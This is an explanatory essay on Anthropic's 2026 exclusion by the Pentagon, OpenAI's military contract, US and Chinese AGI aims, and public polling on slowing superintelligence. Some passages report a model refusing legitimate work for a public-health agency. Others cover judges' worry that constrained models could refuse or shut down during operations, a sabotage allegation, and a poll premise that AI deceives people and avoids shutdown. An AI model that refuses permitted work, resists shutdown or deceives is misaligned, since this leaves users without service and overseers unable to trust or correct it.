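Anthropic, the public benefit corporation that makes the Claude models, accepted military customers early. Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 they started using Claude Gov, a set of models made for national security work. In July 2025 Anthropic won another of the four $200 million agreements, which was to run for two years. These dates are among the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the ruling in one of two lawsuits Anthropic later brought.

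Anthropic gave the Pentagon more freedom than it gave ordinary customers. By January 2026 its terms allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons can kill without a person making the decision. These prohibitions existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see what the military typed into the model. The Pentagon does not seem to have minded the prohibitions at first. Its counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while they were in force, after 18 months of vetting.

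The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to include "any lawful use" language in all the department's AI purchasing contracts. The order made it much harder to agree on an exception for Anthropic.

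Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for the two refusals in his emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator. He thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be disastrous. On surveillance, he mainly argued that existing law was not written to address what AI made possible. If an agency lawfully bought the location records of a million Americans, for example, a team of analysts might read a few hundred of them, but a model could compile a profile of every person without any step breaking the law.

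Anthropic could withdraw the first objection when its models improve, but the second would become stronger because better models would be better at surveillance. The company also told the Pentagon that giving up the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

### The ultimatum and the designation

Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February 2026. According to an account the government does not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said he had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners. He might instead get Claude without restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to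 supply what it needs.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But he wrote that in a few cases AI can "undermine, rather than defend, democratic values", and that he could not in good conscience agree.

President Trump replied the next afternoon, before the deadline, by ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He accused the company of trying to dictate how the military fights. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He said Anthropic's "true objective" was a veto over military operations. The formal designation followed on 3 March, supported by a four-page memorandum from Michael.

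In the memorandum, Michael argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He also complained that the company had wanted a role in approving operational decisions. He later said that at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had suggested that the Pentagon could call them to ask for an exception to a prohibition. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but an officer would understandably not want to call a supplier for permission during a battle.

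The claim about sabotage was weak. Anthropic showed, and no one disputed, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model after the military has installed it. Michael himself wrote to Amodei on 4 March, the day after the designation, that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had used two laws to exclude it. The case in San Francisco concerned a law on defence purchasing and the wider orders by Trump and Hegseth. In the other case, Anthropic asked the federal appeals court in Washington to review its exclusion under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (*Brief of Petitioner*, 2026).

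| | Defence purchasing law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | Judge Rita Lin found for Anthropic on 27 August | Two of three appeal judges found for the Pentagon on 25 September |
| Who can create a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Hostile intent required? | Yes | No, according to the majority |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Largely because Anthropic had criticised it in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
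| Designation in November 2026 | Blocked by a permanent injunction | In force |

Judge Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had given it no chance to respond before the penalty. She also noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. The appeals court had already deferred more to the government in April, when it refused to suspend the designation during a war. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says the judges weighed a contained financial risk to one company against having a court manage how the military obtains vital AI. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported that Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche called the appeals court's order "a resounding victory for military readiness".

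In September the appeals court majority needed only to find Hegseth's judgement reasonable. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and making operations fail. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) identifies two pieces of evidence behind the decision: Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had allegedly said a possible operation would break its terms. The dissenting judge thought this law also required malicious intent.

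The facts in the California case make both pieces of evidence look weak. The refusals involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which had been using the commercial version of Claude instead of Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An unnamed Anthropic executive had apparently questioned Claude's use in the operation while talking to a software supplier, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. Still, worrying about refusals is more reasonable than worrying about sabotage, because a model can refuse a request without anyone at Anthropic intervening, and testing before installation won't reveal every refusal.

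The courts disagreed about motive, and each had some evidence for its view. *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) quotes an April order in which the appeal judges had already described Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the designation. Hegseth did tie his threat to a contract term, and he made it two days before Amodei's public refusal. But Amodei had been arguing the point in essays and interviews for weeks, and the record contains no mention of a supply chain risk until the dispute was in the press. The refusal explains why the Pentagon wanted another supplier much better than it explains why Hegseth tried to stop defence contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

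### The position at the end of 2026

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would grant it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

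Until then, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its contracts. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government needed to win only once. The Pentagon had set a 30 September deadline to end its work with Anthropic, and *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that it was about to finish moving its classified work elsewhere.

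Other parts of the government still want Anthropic's models. Within weeks of the designation, officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, a model with strong cybersecurity skills. In December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that Anthropic had made Mythos 5.2 available to approved public-sector cybersecurity teams through Amazon's cloud for US government customers. Approved customers can use it on data covered by US arms export rules.

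### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI's usage policy explicitly banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when OpenAI deleted the phrase but kept a ban on using its products to develop weapons or harm people. In December 2024 it agreed to work on drone defences with Anduril, a weapons company, and in June 2025 it won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. On 27 February 2026, hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply its models for classified work.

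OpenAI claims to have secured limits much like those that led to Anthropic losing its Pentagon business. According to the company's July 2026 principles, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), its contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems and high-stakes automated decisions. It is strange that the Pentagon would accept these limits from OpenAI when it punished Anthropic for demanding similar ones.

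The contract wording may explain part of it. The language that OpenAI published in February allowed all lawful purposes, and it barred the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. The Pentagon writes its own policy, so it could loosen that limit without asking OpenAI. In an internal memo that leaked to The Information, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater", though he was not a neutral critic because he had just lost the business to OpenAI. If OpenAI did get equally firm limits, Judge Lin's view that the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for its speech becomes more convincing, but outsiders can't tell whether it did without the full contract.

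### Why the companies moved, or didn't

DeepMind's founders obtained a limit on military use because they believed in it, and Google's staff extended the idea to the whole company. Competition is the most likely reason Google gave it up. The Pentagon did not have to threaten Google. OpenAI's case looks similar, except that no staff protest on the scale of the one over Maven preceded its policy change. Revenue is a plausible motive for both companies, though a contract worth at most $200 million is small for either. They may care more about the larger contracts that could follow, or about staying on good terms with a government that can greatly help or hurt them.

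Under state pressure, Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions in the autumn of 2025, but it kept two. It told the court that the designation and the related bans could reduce its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100 per cent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Hegseth had warned Amodei of the consequences before Amodei refused to sign. A company that cared only about income would probably have signed, but conviction may not have been Anthropic's only motive, because the refusal also helped its reputation with safety-minded staff and customers.

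### Who should decide what military AI is for

One argument for supplying the military is that if authoritarian states put AI into their armed forces and the best American developers refuse to help the US military, democracies could lose a war or have to rely on worse systems. Amodei accepts much of this argument, and Anthropic permitted offensive cyber operations that many people would object to.

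The dispute over these limits is also about authority. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government or turn down its business. He objects to a supplier selling the military a vital system and then reserving control over lawful uses of it, because commanders can't base plans on a tool that might not be available. Thayer works for the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration, but his argument would apply equally to a president he disliked.

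The opposing argument is that a company which accepts "all lawful uses" lets its customer decide what its technology is for, because governments change and interpret the law. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which leaves the department to decide what is appropriate. Even if a developer built its model to benefit humanity, it has no contractual say in whether the military uses the model for that purpose after signing such a clause.

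Seventeen former national security officials, including former director of national intelligence Avril Haines, argued in a court filing that developers will stop setting safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can get them excluded (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* also warns that the government can now use the law against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs.

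Thayer's argument is persuasive for operations already under way, where a supplier's veto could get people killed. It is weaker when the supplier states the limit in the contract before the sale, because the Pentagon can plan around it or buy something else. Amodei offered several times to help the department change suppliers. Such a limit would become a real problem if every capable developer insisted on it, because the companies would then be making policy for the country. But in February 2026, Hegseth had other suppliers and said so.

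### Models made for military users

Most of these disputes were about what customers were allowed to do with existing models. Google could delete its list without any researchers changing what they worked on. But there is some evidence that developers have also changed what they build.

Claude Gov is Anthropic's clearest example of adapting models for defence and intelligence work. When the company announced it in June 2025, it said the models refused less often when handling classified material and were better at understanding intelligence and defence documents. These changes required development work, but they seem to have been an adaptation of a general model rather than a separate line of research. OpenAI's project with Anduril went further towards a military purpose, since the companies planned to train models on Anduril's data about drone threats. Vincent also reported that the Pentagon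 had begun deploying "military-tuned" versions of frontier models. For Google, there is clearer public evidence since 2025 of Gemini sales than of research for the military.

Mythos is harder to classify. Anthropic says some organisations in its early-access programme reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July 2026, though unwire.hk points out that Anthropic has not published how serious the flaws were or how many have been fixed. Military agencies want a model that can find such flaws, but banks and software companies do too, so military demand can't be the whole reason Anthropic built it.

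The September ruling may influence research more than any of these contracts. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority concluded that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations, even though the company has no access to the model afterwards. Under that reasoning, a developer could drop every restriction from its contract and still lose the Pentagon's business because of what it trained its model to refuse.

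## How the United States and China name their national AI goals

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), an advisory body to Congress, urged lawmakers to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. This was the first of 32 recommendations in the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 commissioners voted to approve.

The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains, and added that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. These thresholds differ, because a machine that only equalled people in every domain would meet the first but not the second. The second is close to the "Superhuman" level on the scale of Morris and colleagues. A programme using this definition could have ended in a dispute over whether it had succeeded.

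The commission wanted Congress to let the executive branch sign broad multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in a system that requires suppliers to fill government orders before commercial ones. A chipmaker might then have had to fill the AGI project's orders before those of its other customers. But the commission offered no specific funding plans, according to Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China*.

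### Washington's programmes since 2025

The Trump administration described AI development as a race but did not define winning as reaching AGI. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policies, lists the administration's July 2025 strategy under the title "Winning the Race". GovCIO's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* describes a plan to speed up private innovation, build infrastructure and keep the United States dominant in AI. Because dominance has no end point, officials can always say that the race is continuing.

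The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is closer to the commission's proposal in its rhetoric, since the order compares the effort to the Manhattan Project. But its purpose is to speed up science. The order directs the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and data so that researchers can train scientific models and build AI agents to test hypotheses. The department hopes to double the productivity of American research within a decade. The order provided no new money and made the work depend on what Congress appropriates. In December 2025 the department announced investments of more than $320 million, a substantial sum for academic science but a tiny fraction of the hundreds of billions that companies were spending on AI.

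Congress mentioned AGI in the defence authorisation act for 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025. Section 1535 requires the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on AI more advanced than today's, including AGI. The committee must study how the technology may develop, what adversaries are doing and how people could override such systems. The section does not create or fund a programme to build AGI.

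The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026, is a voluntary agreement on how companies supervise their AI, through internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Its name sounds more ambitious than its contents because Trump now calls AI of every kind "super intelligence." The accord doesn't commit the government to building or paying for a machine that outperforms people.

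The US government helps AGI developers in more ways than funding research. The AI Now Institute describes the government under both Biden and Trump as the industry's "chief enabler", using investment, executive authority and a lack of regulation to keep American companies ahead. In November 2026, Trump said he would keep pushing for data centres in the United States and penalise companies that tried to build them abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Such policies help companies that only want to sell office software as well as those trying to build AGI, so they are poor evidence that the government itself wants AGI.

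### China's targets

China's central government has published more numerical targets than the US government, and most of them measure industry or AI adoption. The State Council, China's cabinet, aimed in its 2017 New Generation AI plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In August 2025 it issued the "AI Plus" policy, which promotes AI in science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation.

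| Year | 2017 plan: size of the core AI industry | AI Plus: use of AI devices, agents and similar applications |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Over 150 billion yuan | |
| 2025 | Over 400 billion yuan | |
| 2027 | | Over 70 per cent |
| 2030 | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 90 per cent |

The yuan figures are targets for the industry's value, not budgets. A trillion yuan was about $150 billion when the State Council set them. The adoption targets have no overall budget either, and it is unclear how 70 per cent adoption would be measured. An official under pressure to meet the target might well count a factory whose manager uses a chatbot to draft one email a week.

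In their recommendations for the current five-year plan (2026 to 2030), Communist Party leaders called for AI Plus across the whole economy and for China to seize the "commanding heights" of AI's industrial applications. Five-year plans set priorities for ministries and provinces, but the money comes through annual budgets, state investment funds and banks, so the total for AI is hard to calculate. One identifiable sum is a national AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion), set up in January 2025. The next month, Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, promised 380 billion yuan over three years for cloud and AI infrastructure, more than six times the size of the national fund.

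### Does China want AGI?

People who think China is pursuing AGI can cite official language. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Party's top leadership, called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which translators render as "artificial general intelligence". A month later Beijing's city government published measures to promote it, covering computing power, data and large models. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence was founded in 2020 under Song-Chun Zhu, who returned to China from the University of California, Los Angeles, for the job. He favours agents that learn from little data and perform many tasks.

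Chinese companies have been just as open about pursuing AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has called it the company's main objective, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said it is his laboratory's purpose. Digital Watch reports that USCC commissioner Jacob Helberg emphasised China's rapid advances towards AGI when he defended the proposed Manhattan Project. Helberg was also advising the chief executive of Palantir, a software company with large military contracts, so he was not a disinterested judge.

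The Chinese phrase can also mean "general-purpose AI", which would describe an ordinary chatbot that handles many tasks. Beijing's 2023 measures cover both research on new routes to general intelligence and uses in medicine, finance and city government, so either translation fits part of the document. Since then, the numerical targets in national policy have been for AI adoption. Even the USCC report that proposed the race describes, in its introduction, a Chinese strategy of subsidised high-tech manufacturing, self-sufficiency and exports, and lists AI alongside computer chips, aircraft, batteries and robots.

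The two readings are compatible to some extent. A government can spread today's AI through its factories while its companies pursue AGI with their own money, and wide adoption would bring those companies revenue. Chinese officials' choices are better evidence when the two aims conflict, as with chips. Training the most capable models takes the best chips available, while self-sufficiency means buying Chinese chips that may be worse. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best they could get with a licence, because China was building its own chip industry. He also thought that industry was probably many years behind, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

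If he is right, China has accepted slower progress in AI for the sake of independence, which is hard to reconcile with a sprint to AGI. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because Bessent had political reasons to play down the H200's value to China. Chinese companies could also rent better chips in other countries, though the US Commerce Department moved to restrict this that same week. A government that expected the race to last fifteen years might also sensibly build its own chip factories first.

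Overall, the evidence suggests that China's central government mainly wants AI to spread through the economy, while some of its companies and research institutes want AGI. This is fairly similar to the United States, where the government funds AI for science and defence and leaves AGI mostly to private companies.

### One dialogue, two names

In their accounts of their September 2026 summit in Washington, the two governments gave different names to the same dialogue. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" about the technology's possible benefits to both countries and its possible dangers. The Chinese State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in an otherwise nearly identical sentence (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Both also announced a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"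 dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report through it.

The two governments' different wording doesn't show that Washington wants superintelligence and Beijing doesn't. Trump told reporters that he prefers "SI" because "artificial means it's fake", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House said both leaders had agreed on the term. China's foreign ministry was more careful, politely accepting Trump's use of the term without using it itself. It said that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

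The governments' explanations of the dialogue are more informative than its name. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that a Chinese spokesman called the dialogue a route to "AI for good and for all" and wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. Bessent talked about uncontrollable AI agents and about terrorists or other groups obtaining cyber or biological weapons. Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he would rather not share much with a country it was beating. Neither country's position proves much about what it wants AI for, because a state has an obvious interest in global rules if it feels behind and in avoiding them if it feels ahead.

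Both governments also placed the talks under their trade negotiators. According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, China's commerce ministry said Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had set up the dialogue within the existing economic consultations and had already held a first session. This could mean both governments see AI chiefly as an economic matter, or just that the two officials were already meeting regularly.

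When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the two sides still used different terms for AI, and their accounts of the meeting also differed in substance. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that "SI" should not act autonomously in major military actions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also cites a report by Xinhua, China's state news agency, that Xi had urged the two countries to keep AI under human control, which was an appeal about AI in general rather than an agreement about its military use. The next day Trump announced "joint guardrails", a notable change from September, but KJZZ found no details of what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them.

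### How a claim about a rival becomes a goal

A government can adopt a goal because it believes a rival already has it, and that belief only needs to be plausible to have this effect. In the 1980s, Japan's Fifth Generation project helped DARPA get money for Strategic Computing, even though DARPA's own director came to doubt that the Japanese project was a major threat.

Suppose officials in one country put rough numbers on their possible losses. Holding back while the rival builds AGI would cost them 10. Racing against a rival that is also racing would cost 4, for the money and the accidents that come with haste. Racing alone would cost 2, and if nobody races, nobody loses anything. If p is the probability that the rival is racing, they should race when

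$$4p + 2(1-p) < 10p$$

which is true whenever p is above 0.25. Officials who think there is a 70 per cent chance that the rival is *not* racing would therefore start a programme anyway. The rival's officials then see a real AGI project across the ocean, raise their own estimate and start one too. A claim that was false at the beginning has become true because people acted on it.

The result depends heavily on the invented losses. Aguirre argues that AGI would take power from whoever built it, so the winner of the race would lose as well. If the loss when both countries race is 10 instead of 4, the left side of the inequality becomes 8p + 2, and no possible value of p makes racing worthwhile. People who share his view should oppose the race even if they are certain that China is in it. Whether anyone could control AGI may matter more than China's intentions, which are the subject of much of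 the American argument.

Supporters of an American lead also have an argument that doesn't depend on China's goals. Bessent says Chinese models are already being used in cyberattacks and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay ahead. If he is right, the United States would have reason to keep developing better models even if China wanted AI only for factory automation. This supports having good defences and a lead in useful capabilities, but justifying the pursuit of AGI would take a further argument.

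The AI Now Institute adds that warnings about AI's dangers can intensify the race, because people who believe the technology is extremely powerful may want above all to keep it from China. It also argues that talk of AGI protects investment in the companies that dominate large-scale AI. The companies' interest is a reason to seek evidence for the claim about China from sources that don't stand to profit from it, though it doesn't make the claim false.

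### Evidence of a race

If China were racing to AGI through an effort like the Manhattan Project, observers should see officials moving scarce chips and leading researchers from commercial products into one or a few large training projects, probably with increasing secrecy. Officials would also buy or smuggle the best foreign chips, even if this hurt Chinese chipmakers, and central funds would put far more than 60 billion yuan into general models. Evidence against a race would include chips spread across many provinces and companies and used mostly to serve customers, and officials being promoted for meeting AI adoption targets. A strong Chinese model is poor evidence either way, since a company might build one to win customers.

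The same test gives mixed results for the United States too. The US government licensed H200 sales to China, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured selling US chips there. A government convinced that it was in a race for a decisive weapon would be unlikely to sell its rival advanced chips. But on 20 November Trump said he wanted China to get only "older chips" and could accept selling it none.

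American estimates of the race have changed much more than the conclusion. In 2024 the USCC called the two countries "neck and neck" across critical technologies, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, and wanted the government to race. In September 2026 Trump claimed a lead of at least a year and refused to slow down. The two assessments covered different things, and a country that is ahead may reasonably want to stay ahead. But if supporters of the race would go faster whether the contest is close or the United States is comfortably ahead, they should say what evidence about China would persuade them to slow down.

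Congress has asked for a better assessment. The Pentagon's steering committee on advanced AI has to report its findings, including those on adversaries, by the end of January 2027.

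## Public opinion and the calls to halt or slow superintelligence

In September 2026, when Trump refused to slow AI down, 64 per cent of Americans thought it was developing too quickly (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). The figure comes from AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago. But few polls cover AGI, and people who want slower AI may be thinking of chatbots, their jobs or a data centre near their home.

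### What Americans say they want from AGI

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), which campaigns against building superintelligence and whose executive director is Aguirre, published one of the few detailed polls on AGI. The firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults online for it between 29 September and 5 October 2025.

Respondents first read two definitions, which appear in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). "Expert-level AI" meant autonomous systems that pursue complex goals and match skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, which is close to what many people call AGI. "Superhuman AI" meant systems that far exceed the best human performance at nearly all intellectual tasks.

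The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 83 per cent of survey respondents considered curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, 70 per cent said the same of faster economic growth, and 60 per cent of competing with other countries. But 57 per cent opposed developing it under current conditions, including 17 per cent who thought nobody should ever develop it and 40 per cent who wanted proof of safety and control first.

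Opposition rose to 64 per cent for superhuman AI. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* splits this into 30 per cent who would never accept it and 34 per cent who would accept it once it was confirmed to be safe and controllable. The second group could come to support the companies' goal.

*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes FLI's president, Max Tegmark, as claiming that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He apparently counted everyone except the 5 per cent who wanted development as quickly as possible. The rest included about 11 per cent who were happy for companies to build superhuman AI through normal business processes and 16 per cent whom the pollster classed as ambiguous.

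The definitions may also have affected the answers. It was reasonable to tell respondents that supporters expected great benefits and critics warned of extreme risks, but respondents also read that many researchers thought superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within weeks. Expert-level AI was also defined as autonomous, so some people may have objected more to machines acting on their own than to machines with expert skills.

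FLI also says that better-informed people want more caution. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what AI can already do, and 71 per cent of high scorers opposed developing expert-level AI under current conditions, compared with 45 per cent of low scorers. However, people earned points for knowing that AI can already deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down. Believing this gives people an extra reason to worry, so the choice of questions probably accounts for part of the difference. People who rated their own knowledge of AI as advanced or expert were unusually open to development without restrictions.

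### How the question changes the answer

Polls by news organisations and universities, which don't campaign on superintelligence, have also found that Americans are wary of AI. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* report two of the polls below, and Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports a third. The questions are paraphrased.

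| Poll | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | 2,140 adults, 24–28 September 2026 | How fast is AI developing in the United States? | 64% too quickly, 27% about right, 8% too slowly |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 1,277 adults, four days to 20 September 2026 | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Reuters/Ipsos | The same | Which matters more, safe and responsible AI or staying ahead of the world? | 73% safe, 23% ahead |
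| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | Adults on a standing Ipsos panel, October 2026 | Is AI good or bad for society? | 57% bad, 42% good |
| Annenberg | About 1,300 adults, 2026 | Has the government done enough to regulate AI? | 65% too little |

Support for international competition looked very different in two of these polls, which asked about it in different ways. Reuters/Ipsos made people choose between safety and staying ahead, and only 23 per cent chose staying ahead. A week later, AP-NORC asked people to rate several priorities separately. A little under half rated competing with China as extremely or very important, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), while about 80 per cent gave keeping AI under human control the same rating.

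This gap can appear without anyone changing their mind. Suppose that 45 people out of 100 think competing with China is very important, but 22 of them think safety is more important still. If a survey asks people to rate each goal, 45 will rate competition as very important, but only 23 will choose it if they have to pick between the two. A politician who wants to speed up could quote the first number and an opponent the second. Neither number shows how much of its lead the United States should give up for a given improvement in safety, which is roughly what a government would have to decide. It is also hard for respondents to reject an option that includes the phrase "safely and responsibly."

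CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. That fits the Reuters/Ipsos result, but gives little support to the view, held by 30 per cent in the FLI poll, that superhuman AI should never be built.

These polls cover only the United States, while OpenAI says its AGI should benefit all of humanity. People elsewhere may be more hopeful. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites Ipsos surveys in 30 countries. In many of them, the share of people who think AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks rose between 2022 and 2025.

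### What researchers want

AI researchers are also divided over pursuing AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people for a report published in March 2025. Seventy-seven per cent prioritised designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly, and 23 per cent chose AGI. In *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, Salvaggio (2025) uses this result to argue that governments should stop planning around the companies' promises. He also co-wrote the paper by Blili-Hamelin and colleagues against treating AGI as a north-star goal, a single aim meant to guide the whole field.

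The survey question may make opposition to AGI look stronger than it is. A laboratory can pursue AGI and still insist on an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and few researchers would say they wanted an unacceptable one. It is perhaps more surprising that almost a quarter of respondents chose AGI. The Decoder reports that 67 per cent of respondents came from academia, so the survey mostly missed the people who train the largest models.

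Some respondents may also have rejected AGI as a goal because they thought current methods would not achieve it. Seventy-six per cent said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They were judging AI as it was in early 2025 or earlier, and some may have changed their minds since.

Elon University canvassed several hundred experts and then, in July 2025, surveyed 1,005 US adults with the same questions about how AI would affect people by 2035. The questions were not about AGI. Elon University's *Poll* found the public considerably more negative than the experts about AI's effects on curiosity, creativity and decision-making, and more likely to answer "don't know". The experts may understand the technology better, but those who have built careers on AI also have reasons to be hopeful about it. Together with the AAAI survey, this suggests that researchers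 can doubt AGI as a goal and still be more optimistic about AI than the public.

### A prohibition with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) released its poll together with a campaign. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers will do it "safely and controllably". Fortune (2025) reported more than 1,000 signatories at the launch on 22 October 2025, and the total later passed 71,000.

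The first signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, along with five Nobel laureates, evangelical leaders, Prince Harry and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon also signed, so an American politician would find it hard to dismiss the list as the work of one party.

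Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed the statement, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. His description fits the condition about scientific consensus but fits the one about public support less well, because people could refuse superintelligence even after scientists agreed it was safe. In FLI's own poll, 16 per cent already accepted development. If everyone who wanted proof of safety were satisfied, support would rise to only 50 per cent, and 30 per cent would still say never.

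The statement does not specify whether 50 per cent support would count as strong buy-in, who would judge the scientific consensus, or who would enforce the prohibition. These omissions presumably made it easier for Rice and Bannon to sign the same text. The prohibition covers only superintelligence, so a company could comply and still build a system as capable as most skilled adults. The statement would therefore limit how far OpenAI could go but would not require it to abandon its stated goal of AGI.

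### What "Pacing the Frontier" asked for

The second campaign began inside the companies. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A copy of the list of signatories that akrolsmir (2026) posted that day, in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows that 267 of them were anonymous.

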